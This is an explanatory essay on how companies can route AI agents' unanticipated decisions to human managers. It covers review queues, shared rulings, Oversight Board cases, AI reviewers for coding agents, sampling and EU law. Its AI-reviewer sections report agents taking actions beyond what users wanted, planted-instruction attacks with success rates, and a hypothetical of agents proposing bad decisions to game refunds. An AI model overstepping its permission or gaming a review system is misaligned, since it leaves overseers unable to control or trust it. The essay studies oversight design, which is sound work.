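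A summary of the barter offer might read: "I need a decision by Friday. The supplier offers a year of boxes, worth about $9,000, for 40 shelving units. It missed two of 40 deliveries last year. I have not checked whether the warehouse needs the shelving. If I hear nothing, I will decline." The fourth sentence is probably the most valuable, because it gives the manager a missing check that a smoother summary would leave out.

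Reading back the ruling also takes little time. If the manager types "fine, but only the old ones", the agent can reply that it will offer the 25 units bought before 2015, then wait for confirmation. In Austin, the car's software could have returned the message "Signals off, so I will now pass the school bus" before moving. That would have taken a few seconds and might have prompted the reviewer to look again, if the mistake came from the wording or from pressing the wrong button. It would not have helped if the reviewer couldn't see the lights.

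### The cost of more context

I-PASS suggests that arranging the same facts better can take almost no extra time, but adding facts usually takes longer. Suppose fuller files add 30 seconds to each of the purchasing managers' five-minute cases. With ten managers and 100 referrals an hour, the average wait would rise from 1.5 minutes to nearly five. If the files added a full minute, the managers would be busy all the time and the queue would grow without limit. The company would then need two more managers to bring the wait back below 1.5 minutes.

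The extra minute may be worth the $1 it costs the company at $60 an hour. If a wrong decision about the barter offer would lose $2,000, the minute pays for itself as long as it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 0.05 percentage points. If the managers are fully occupied and could save $11 a minute on other cases, the additional context has to lower that chance by at least 0.55 points.

More material can make a ruling worse. A manager who receives 40 pages may skim them and miss the sentence about late deliveries, which would have been near the top of a one-page file. A longer file also takes longer to prepare and read, so its facts are older by the time the manager decides.

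It therefore makes sense to vary the amount of information with the case. For a $200 order that the company can return, a few lines are enough. For a deal that gives away company property, the manager should have the trace, the contract and the reasons against the deal. If a robotaxi reviewer normally answers in six seconds, adding five seconds of rewound video to every request would nearly double the handling time. The extra time would be wasted on a check of whether the seats are clean, but worthwhile for a question about a stopped school bus.

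The agent must choose between a short and a full file before anyone rules on the case, and it can misjudge what is at stake for the same reason it needed to ask. A button that lets the manager request more information would correct some of these choices, but only when the manager suspects that something is missing. Some facts are not in any file. The manager might discover that the shelving is too rusty to trade only by walking over to the warehouse, which takes 15 minutes, enough time to handle three other referrals.

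## Turning rulings into rules

A manager who walks to the warehouse before approving the exchange spends a quarter of an hour on one offer. If another supplier offers another agent printer paper for some old desks next week, and that agent asks a different manager, the second manager will repeat much of the same thinking. The company could instead decide each kind of case once and give the answer to every agent. The reviewers' work would then grow with the number of new kinds of case, which may be far smaller than the number of individual cases.

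### From a ruling to a norm

Suppose the manager lets the agent trade the 25 shelving units bought before 2015. The record should include the reasons as well as the answer: nobody was using the shelving, someone had valued it, and the company would have bought the boxes anyway. The next agent could not tell from the word "approved" alone whether the manager accepted barter in general or just wanted to get rid of some shelves.

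Someone then has to decide how widely the ruling applies. A norm about old shelving and this one supplier would be safe, but it would hardly ever apply again. "Agents may barter" would cover far too much, including the forklift. A norm in between might let agents exchange surplus equipment worth up to $2,000 for goods the company already buys. Like the general words Hart discussed, "surplus" has doubtful cases, so the new norm will produce a few referrals.

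The company can test the draft against earlier rulings. For example, a manager may have refused last year to trade in 30 old laptops because their disks held customer records. The draft would have allowed that trade, so it needs an exception for anything that stores data. This test only finds conflicts with rulings that somebody wrote down.

Next, the norm has to reach all 1,000 agents, including those in the middle of a negotiation. It also has to reach the software around them. If that software still sends a manager every deal that gives away company property, the new norm will save no work.

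Finally, somebody has to watch what the agents do with the norm and revise it. For example, suppliers may learn about the limit and start valuing every piece of used furniture at $1,999.

### How much sharing saves

Let n be the number of decisions the agents have made. A simple assumption is that

kinds of unanticipated case met so far = k × n^β

where k is a constant and β is at most 1. If β is 1, new kinds keep turning up at the same rate forever. The lower β is, the more often the agents meet a kind they have met before. If they refer only the first case of each kind, ten times the decisions bring 10^β times the referrals. With β at 0.7, that is five times. When agents share no rulings, referrals are proportional to decisions, so ten times the decisions bring ten times the referrals.

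Linguists use the same formula, known as Heaps' law, for the number of different words in a text. For English, β is often around 0.5. Nobody seems to have measured β for the questions AI agents ask, so 0.7 is only an illustration.

The 1,000 purchasing agents meet about 800 unanticipated cases in an eight-hour day, or 200,000 in a year of 250 working days. If k is set so that the first of these cases counts as the first kind, the formula gives these totals:

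| | Referrals in the first year, 1,000 agents | Referrals in the first year, 10,000 agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, β = 0.5 | 450 | 1,400 | 3.2 times |
| Shared, β = 0.7 | 5,100 | 26,000 | 5 times |
| Shared, β = 0.9 | 59,000 | 470,000 | 7.9 times |
| Not shared | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 10 times |

Most of the work comes early. If β is 0.7, the smaller company's managers would receive about 108 referrals on the first day and 14 a day by the end of the year.

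A ruling that will become a norm takes longer than a quick answer to one agent, because someone has to write down the reasons, set the scope and run the tests. At β = 0.7, the company could spend more than three hours on each kind of case before sharing rulings took longer than answering all 200,000 questions at five minutes each. At β = 0.9, it would reach that point at 17 minutes, which leaves little time for careful drafting.

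Sharing rulings also helps with surges. When the large supplier goes bankrupt and 600 agents ask what to do about their orders, one ruling could apply to them all, much as Waymo's blackout marker does for its cars. But the software has to detect that the 600 questions are the same and hold 599 of them until a manager answers the other one.

All of this depends on agents recognising what kind of case they are handling. An agent that misses a relevant ruling asks again, which takes five minutes of a manager's time. If it instead applies a ruling that doesn't fit, no one is alerted. If this happened in 2% of the 200,000 cases, it would produce 4,000 wrong decisions a year, compared with the 5,100 referrals.

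Rulings also have to transfer from one setting to another. The ruling on barter may be right for a warehouse in Ohio and wrong for one in Germany, where the tax rules differ.

The formula also leaves out the work of reconsidering old rulings as prices, laws and suppliers change. Suppose the company has to reconsider a fifth of its rulings every year. In the tenth year, the 1,000 agents would meet about 1,800 new kinds of case, but the managers would also have about 4,800 old rulings to reconsider, which by then would be most of their work.

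### Exceptions that stay local

Since the early 1990s, pathologists have used a method called ripple-down rules to turn corrections into rules. The method grew out of work on a program that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), Compton and Jansen argued that experts justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the alternatives they have in mind at the time. If a programmer turns such a justification into a general rule, the rule tends to fail in cases the expert was not thinking about.

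Ripple-down rules therefore attach each correction to the rule that produced the mistake. In the purchasing example, the result might look like this:

- If a supplier proposes an exchange, refuse.
  - Except if the company's item is surplus and worth up to $2,000: accept.
    - Except if the item stores data: ask a manager.

Suppose the last line does not exist yet and an agent proposes to accept an exchange of laptops. A manager objects. The program shows the laptops next to the old shelving, the case that led to the second rule, and prompts the manager to name a relevant difference. The manager answers that the laptops store data, and the program adds that as an exception. The exception can change the outcome only for cases that the second rule would have accepted, so the manager does not have to reread the whole purchasing code to check for other effects.

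One of the first large systems of this kind, PEIRS, wrote comments on chemical pathology reports at a Sydney hospital. A staff pathologist added more than 950 rules in its first nine months, as part of routine work and without any programming skills. Each rule took about three minutes, or roughly 48 hours in total. Compton and colleagues reported in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006) that a laboratory using a commercial successor added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months while the software interpreted six million cases, or one new rule for every 375 cases. At a minute or two per rule, the experts spent between 9 and 18 hours a month adding rules. β can't be estimated from these totals because that would require counts at several points in time.

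Beamtree (2023), which sells the software, describes a larger sample of 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011. The software released 85.4% of them without a person checking them. The rest, about 1.1 million, contained a pattern that the software did not recognise or one that a pathologist had chosen to see every time. Some rulings therefore require a person to look at every matching case, and sharing those rulings saves no work. The 85.4% figure also doesn't show how many reports were right.

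Keeping exceptions local means that some have to be repeated. The exception for laptops covers exchanges, but an agent that sells or donates old laptops needs the same exception under another rule. This happened in PEIRS with reports that needed several comments, where the pathologist had to add similar rules more than once.

Pathology also suits the method unusually well. A report is mostly a fixed list of measurements, so an expert can nearly always point to a difference that is in the program's data. The manager, however, might object to a deal because the supplier's new owner has a bad reputation, which the company's database may not record.

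### The Oversight Board's few decisions

The Oversight Board makes a few elaborate corrections, whereas the pathologists made thousands of small ones. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Many of the appeals were probably about ordinary mistakes that raised no new question, but the Board cannot have much effect unless its reasoning is also applied to posts it never sees.

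Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta must assess whether it can apply a decision to identical content in a parallel context. The Board can also recommend changes to the rules. Meta may decline these recommendations but must respond within 60 days. According to Turner, it had responded to 326 by the end of 2025.

It is hard to establish how many of the Oversight Board's recommendations Meta has carried out. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, puts the figure at 75% of more than 300. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but this includes recommendations still in progress and work Meta says it already does. As of August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations, or 19%, and partially implemented another 47.

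The work can also take years. An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete and 49 in progress. One of the completed recommendations, made in 2021, was to provide figures on government requests to remove posts under Meta's own rules. Meta marked it as partly implemented, citing mainly reports it publishes for the European Union and Turkey.

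Still, some decisions have had a wide effect. After a 2022 case about a video of a sexual assault in India, the Board asked Meta to make an exception for posts that raise awareness of such abuse. In the three months from December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria. One case therefore settled the principle for thousands of others, but it may not have saved much reviewing, because the Board wanted only Meta's specialised teams to apply the exception, and they would have to look at each post.

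Another recommendation led Meta to relax its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". The word had caused more removals than any other. The Board then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5%. The Board compared two periods without a control group, and events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

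Adopting a new rule also does not guarantee that it will work. After the 2022 Brazilian election, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a way to measure how well it protects elections, and in June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had built one. But in October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still published no measure of how effective its enforcement is (Oversight Board, 2026). It was responding to new mistakes, including the removal of an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections. The Board could not see why cross-check, which exists to prevent such mistakes, did not cover the account.

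### Guidance that went missing

A company can also make a good rule and then lose it. Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been imprisoned on a Turkish island since 1999. Facebook, as Meta was then called, classified him as a dangerous individual and removed posts that supported him. In 2017, partly because of international concern about his solitary confinement, it wrote internal guidance that allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people it had classified this way.

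According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan’s isolation*, Facebook failed to transfer the guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. Nor had the company shared it throughout its policy team. A copy remained in an annex to the training material, where moderators were unlikely to find it.

In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and called for a discussion about ending his isolation. A moderator removed the post, and a second upheld the removal. Facebook found the missing guidance only when it had to explain its decision to the Board. It restored the post in April but had not put the guidance back by the end of June. It had done so by August, according to Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago*.

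Nobody knows how many posts Facebook wrongly removed in those three years. The company told the Oversight Board that working this out was "not technically feasible", and it did not collect error rates for individual rules or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. The public had never seen the exception, so users whose posts were removed could not point out that Facebook was breaking its own rule.

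The Board thought the post should have stayed up even without the guidance, since the post did not support violence or the PKK. It was therefore removed partly because both moderators read "support" too broadly, and not only because the note was lost.

If Facebook also trained its automated systems on the mistaken removals from those years, they would have learned to remove the same kind of post. The Oversight Board recommended taking such examples out of the training data. In a later case, the Board noted that Meta had taken no action, on the grounds that the guidance did not directly contribute to automated enforcement.

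Software developers routinely guard against this sort of loss by keeping a test for each problem they have fixed and running all the tests again after every major change. Facebook could have kept one example post for each piece of guidance and sent the examples to moderators working in the new system. In 2018, those moderators would probably have marked a post about Öcalan's confinement for removal. The purchasing company can do this more easily, because it can give its agents the old barter offer every time it updates them and check that they still answer correctly.

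### A wrong ruling in an image bank

Meta can also apply a ruling to other posts automatically. When reviewers decide that an image breaks a rule, they can add it to a Media Matching Service bank. Software converts the image into a short string of data called a hash, compares it with the hashes of other images on the platform, and can remove the matches. Defining a kind of case as copies of the same picture largely solves the problem of recognising it, but ignores why someone posted each copy.

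In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest with three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed it because it matched an image in Meta's image bank on criminal organisations. Meta later admitted that the cartoon broke no rule. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that a reviewer had added it to the bank by mistake, even though Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding an image to this kind of bank.

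The bank then removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. Meta had made the wrong ruling into a rule, but each successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the bank.

The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the post. But when the Board took up the case a month later, nobody at Meta had reviewed the image. The total number of removals is not public, because Meta barred the Board from disclosing it.

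In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022), Meta responded that no single team could fix all of its banks at once, because different teams run them. It expected more of them to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against an image after a few successful appeals until someone reviews it again. Meta also moves images that reviewers have cleared to "ignore" banks, so that the software takes no action against them in future. It declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that these would give an incomplete picture of its enforcement.

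The circuit breaker is better than an alert because it suspends the rule if nobody responds, but it can still trigger too late. The cartoon had been online for 16 months, so the software was evidently searching old posts and could have removed many copies before the first user appealed.

Companies share some of these rulings with each other. CDT (2022), an American digital rights organisation, pointed out in its comment on the case that Meta takes part in a shared database of hashes for terrorist content, and that it was unclear whether the bank included hashes from that database. If one company adds an image to a shared database by mistake, others may remove the image too, and a successful appeal to one company does not necessarily restore it at the others.

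The purchasing company would face the same risk with its new norms. If its managers are wrong 4% of the time, and equally reliable on common and rare kinds of case, sharing their rulings does not change the average share of wrong decisions. But once a wrong ruling on a common kind of deal becomes a norm, it could affect thousands of purchases instead of one. The repetition also makes the mistake easier to find and stop, if somebody counts the complaints and has the power to suspend the norm.

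### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers often disagree about cases where neither answer is clearly wrong, and then it matters a great deal whose ruling becomes the norm.

Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 65% of its cases about posts removed under rules on restricted goods. People mostly bring disputes they expect to win, so the rate for all such removals must be much lower. Still, two sets of reviewers can treat contested cases very differently, and these are the cases that most need a rule.

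Suppose 70% of the purchasing managers would allow an exchange like the barter offer and 30% would refuse it. If they answer each agent separately, suppliers will get inconsistent answers to the same question. If the first ruling becomes the norm, the answers will be consistent, but every agent has a 30% chance of following the minority view. A majority vote among three randomly chosen managers reduces that chance to 22%, and a vote among five reduces it to 16%. Five managers spending five minutes each use 25 minutes in total, which is reasonable if the ruling replaces dozens of referrals.

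The Oversight Board does something similar. A panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the whole Board has to approve it.

Voting helps much less when opinion is nearly even. If the managers divide 55 to 45, a panel of five will side with the minority 41% of the time. The company might do better to let the head of purchasing choose, and to record that the managers were split and why. If exchanges start to go badly, the next manager will know the norm was a close call and can reopen it.

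## Sharing the work through AI reviewers, tiers and sampling

Norms made from earlier rulings help only with cases that resemble an earlier one. For other cases, the purchasing company can save managers' time by having software decide some of them, or by letting agents act and checking a few of their decisions later. Either way, people see fewer cases, so it matters how often the software is wrong and whether anyone would notice its mistakes.

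### AI reviewers in coding agents

An AI reviewer is a second AI model that handles the agent's requests in place of a person, deciding the routine ones and passing on the rest. OpenAI released one for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. In August, Anthropic made its own version, auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the saving with a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work freely. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, which left three questions for the user.

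Anthropic's reviewer first runs a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower step that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something.

The developers tested their reviewers on several sets of dangerous actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test by outsiders that had less favourable results. The testers gave Anthropic's agent ordinary maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old files, and varied how precisely they worded the instructions.

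| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Anthropic, August 2026: one planted command for each of 1,053 testers | 11% | Not tested |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic actions that went too far, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
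| BestHub: 253 actions from maintenance tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The third row is the easiest to compare with human review, because the testers saw the same commands and missed 86% of them. But the testers had little at stake. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

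The 81% in the last row includes risky actions that the AI reviewer never saw. BestHub's percentages imply that these made up 51 of the 115 missed actions. Anthropic's software automatically allows some actions, including edits to files inside the project, because a user can undo those later. The reviewer still missed 70% of the risky actions that did reach it. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because an AI model did most of the labelling in this test, and vague instructions make it hard to tell what the user wanted.

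In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a set of code changes, and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the history of those changes. This weakness is worrying in unanticipated cases, where permission is often the only question. An AI reviewer might take the manager's approval for trading 25 old shelving units as approval for trading the rest.

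AI reviewers can also defend against attackers who plant instructions in material that an agent reads. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, such attacks succeeded 19% of the time against an OpenAI model with no reviewer and 5.8% with OpenAI's reviewer. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but auto mode's reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models without it.

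### The ten cases that are left

Suppose an AI reviewer settles 90 of the 100 referrals that the purchasing agents make each hour. The other ten will probably take longer than the usual five minutes each, because they are the ones the AI reviewer could not settle. The five-minute average could have come from 90 easy cases at four minutes and ten hard ones at 14. The hard cases would then need 140 minutes of work each hour, enough for 2.3 managers, whereas at five minutes each they would occupy less than one. In this example, settling 90% of the cases removes only 72% of the managers' work.

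The number of managers on duty falls even less, because small teams need proportionally more spare capacity. Before, ten managers kept the average wait at 1.5 minutes. The Erlang C formula now gives an average wait of 2.2 minutes with four managers and about half a minute with five, so the company needs five to keep the wait from getting longer.

Halving the team saves $300 an hour at $60 per manager. If the AI reviewer is wrong in 5% of the cases it settles and the managers would have been wrong in 4%, the change adds 0.9 mistakes an hour. Those mistakes outweigh the saving if they cost more than $333 each on average. The AI reviewer could also be more accurate than the managers, especially late in the afternoon.

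Bad proposals are no longer rare among the cases the managers see, which should help them stay alert. But they no longer get easy cases in between, and a new manager has none to learn from. This adds to the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

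An AI reviewer helps most if it fails in different places from the agent. Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong, q the probability that the reviewer is wrong, and r the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If an agent and its AI reviewer are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the reviewer catches nine in ten of the agent's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong in 3.25% of cases and the reviewer catches about two-thirds of the agent's mistakes, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none.

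*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between AI models that judged the same claims. It warns that the correlation may be higher when one model judges text another wrote, as an AI reviewer does.

Using a reviewer from a different company should help, but perhaps not very much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. According to *Pramana* (2026), that research found that, overall, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce 33% on a question with three wrong options. Using a different kind of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type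 of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

The reviewer also needs something independent to check against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI model reviewing code without a specification can only compare the code with itself. Here the norm base serves as the specification, but it doesn't cover unanticipated cases. It contains nothing about barter, for example, so the agent and the AI reviewer both have to guess what the company would want, and similar models will tend to guess alike. The company can at least give the reviewer facts that the agent did not select.

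People and AI reviewers also share some errors. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the AI reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053. The human testers refused six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Using both together would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. More careful people would have caught more, but the commands that the AI reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

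### Tiers of reviewers

Human reviewers can work in tiers too, as Meta's do. Suppose junior buyers spend three minutes on each of the 100 referrals and pass 20 of them to senior managers, who spend ten minutes on each. The total is 500 minutes, as before, but only 200 of them come from senior managers. The 20 cases also need an extra handoff, and the junior buyers have to recognise which cases are beyond them. A buyer who has never thought about the tax on barter, for example, may see the boxes as a simple bargain and not pass the case on.

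A company can also assign cases to tiers by what is at stake. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends no approval for actions that only read data, one reviewer for low-risk changes, and stricter approval, sometimes by several people, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises sorting requests by fixed rules, because an attacker could plant text that causes an AI model to classify a dangerous request as harmless. But fixed rules can misclassify cases they did not foresee. For example, a rule that sorts purchases by price would put the barter offer, at $0, in the lowest tier.

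Each tier that can clear cases may also clear a dangerous one by mistake. The quick filter in Anthropic's reviewer, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but it also released about one in nine of the dangerous actions the filter had caught, raising the total missed to 17%. OpenAI similarly accepted that a code review tool would find somewhat fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a noisy safeguard.

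### Checking a sample afterwards

If the company can reverse a decision, a manager does not have to see it beforehand. The AI reviewer in the example settles 720 cases in an eight-hour day. Checking all of them at four minutes each would take 48 hours, while checking a random 5% would take less than two and a half hours.

A week of this produces 180 checked cases. If the AI reviewer is wrong 4% of the time, the managers would expect to find about seven mistakes, but chance could easily put their estimate of the error rate anywhere between 1% and 7%. The sample is large enough to show if the reviewer has become much worse, but a mistake that occurs in one case per thousand has only about a one-in-six chance of appearing in it.

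The managers can sample some cases more heavily than others, for instance half of the deals above $5,000 and one in 50 of the rest. Each mistake they find in the large deals then represents about two mistakes among all such deals, and each one they find in the small deals represents about 50. To make these estimates, they need to know each case's chance of selection. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends audits of this kind because an AI judge's error rate can depend on whose work it is judging. A company that upgrades its purchasing agents should therefore measure its AI reviewer's error rate again, even if the reviewer has not changed.

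Catch rates can also vary between kinds of case. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes AI judges that are lenient in some areas and strict in others, which an average over all cases hides. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Randall Degges of the security company Snyk gave a popular rule of thumb: log the AI's decisions, have people check whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the human as agreement approaches 100%. This works for routine decisions but can miss failures on unanticipated cases. Only about one in 1,000 of the purchasing agents' decisions is an unanticipated case, so agents that got all of them wrong could still agree with the managers 99.9% of the time.

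### Budgets, charges and caps

The company can fix the amount of human review time in advance and use it where it helps most, instead of hiring enough reviewers to handle everything the agents ask. Suppose that reviewing 20 of the 100 referrals would save $200 each and reviewing the other 80 would save $10 each. Reviewing all 100 takes 500 minutes and saves $4,800. Reviewing only the 20 most valuable takes 100 minutes and saves $4,000, which is 83% of the benefit for a fifth of the time.

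The saving depends on the ranking. If only 12 of the 20 valuable cases make it into the top 20, the saving drops to $2,480, and picking cases at random would save $960. An agent that has misunderstood a situation will probably also misjudge how much a review of it would help. The managers would never find out, because they don't see the low-ranked cases. Setting aside a tenth of the budget for randomly chosen cases would show them some of the cases they are missing.

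Mitchell and colleagues also treat expert attention as scarce, and they suggest reviewing related actions in batches. A manager who sees a week's packaging orders together might notice that five agents have bought the same boxes, which nobody would learn from approving the orders one at a time. But batches also make it tempting to approve everything after reading only the first page.

Another approach is to charge for each referral. The department that runs an agent could pay $5 for five minutes of a manager's time. That price is about right on a quiet day but far too low on a busy one. When the load on ten managers rises from 114 referrals an hour to 118, the average wait rises from eight minutes to 28. Each of those four extra referrals adds about ten hours of waiting, summed across all the agents. A charge that rose with the length of the queue would encourage departments to hold back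 questions that can wait.

A department could also avoid the charge by telling its agents to guess instead of asking, particularly if another department would suffer from the mistakes. The company could refund the charge whenever a manager changes the agent's proposed decision, so that departments pay only for questions that didn't change the decision. It would then have to watch for agents that deliberately propose bad decisions to get the refund.

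A cap is simpler. The agents average 0.8 referrals each per working day, so if they ask independently, a cap of three a day would affect about nine of the 1,000 agents on an ordinary day. Some of those nine may be malfunctioning, but others will be facing unusual circumstances, such as five orders at a bankrupt supplier. An agent that reaches the cap should therefore stop, and someone should look at it, because letting it decide alone would remove supervision from the agents most likely to need it.

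Anthropic uses a related limit, on refusals rather than questions. After its AI reviewer has refused three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is available. Reaching this limit brings in a person, whereas a cap on questions would stop the agent from asking one. There seems to be no published test of a charge or a cap on the questions that AI agents send to people.

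### Who answers for the ruling

Neither the purchasing agent nor an AI reviewer can take the blame for a bad barter deal. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, wants "accountability end to end", according to an article in The Next Web. The person who deploys an agent stays responsible for what it does, even without having approved the particular step. When an agent acts for Brandwine, Amazon's logs record that it acted on his behalf, rather than recording the action as his own. The same article reports IBM's warning that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". A manager who has eight seconds to approve an action is easy to blame if it goes wrong, but provides little protection against mistakes.

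Making someone responsible for an AI reviewer only helps if that person has some control over it. A buyer who started the purchasing agent may have no say over a reviewer that the whole company shares. The head of purchasing would be a better choice, because they can rewrite the reviewer's instructions or switch it off.

### The dispute over human review

Brandwine also said that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people are inconsistent and get worse as they repeat the task. IT Brew reported that Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, told a conference in March 2026 that "a human in the loop is not the solution for the long-term", at least for large operations. Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company*, quotes Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, as saying "We will never have enough humans to insert in all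 those loops."

Others in the industry were more hesitant. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx doubted that most companies' security was mature enough to let AI control it, and David Boda of the British building society Nationwide said he would not let an agent lead his defences today. Amazon's own cloud guidance still recommends human approval for high-risk actions.

Smith and Brandwine have the stronger argument when decisions are numerous and similar and the company can test whether the answers are right. Decisions about blocking network attacks are often like this, and a person may be too slow to make them anyway. Diya Jolly, of the accounting software company Xero, said at the event where Maybury spoke that an agent can go far by itself when there is a clear right answer, but that it is hard to remove the human from a decision that involves judgment. Nearly all unanticipated cases involve judgment.

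Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to human oversight for a different reason. In a 2022 paper he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems by giving false reassurance. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that any proposed oversight works, before using either. This is more demanding than Brandwine's position. If people cannot check a system's decisions properly, Green concludes that the agency may have to do without the system, whereas the security executives would automate the checking.

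Another argument for human rulings does not depend on accuracy. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, some kinds of judgment should belong to people who could face the same judgment. A judge can be sued and a moderator can have a post removed, but an AI reviewer can't be subject to its own rulings. This argument has little force for rules about cardboard boxes, but much more for rules about what people may say or who receives a benefit.

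People can more easily keep authority over new norms than over every action. If rulings become norms and new kinds of case appear at the middle rate in the earlier example, the company's managers would face about 14 new kinds a day by the end of the first year. An AI reviewer could draft each norm, a person would have time to read the draft and decide whether to adopt it, and the reviewer could then apply the norms that were adopted.

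### What European law requires

Three European laws limit how far an AI reviewer can replace a person, and they do so in different ways.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

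These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

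Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. An AI reviewer could therefore handle routine checks as one of the oversight measures, as long as people can still oversee the whole arrangement, including the AI reviewer. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and an AI reviewer cannot be one of them. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

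Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which already applies, gives users of online platforms a right to complain about decisions such as the removal of a post. Paragraph 6 requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. An AI reviewer may sort the complaints, collect the context and propose an answer, but it may not decide alone. The paragraph sets no minimum time for the staff member's review, so a platform might try to comply by having one person approve hundreds of proposed answers an hour.

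Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Adding an AI reviewer doesn't change these rules, because the decision is still fully automated. Adding a human who rubber-stamps the decision may not change much either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it.

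The European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states dropped the change in a later draft. The wider package was still under negotiation on 21 May, when the Council of the EU circulated a revised text in *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

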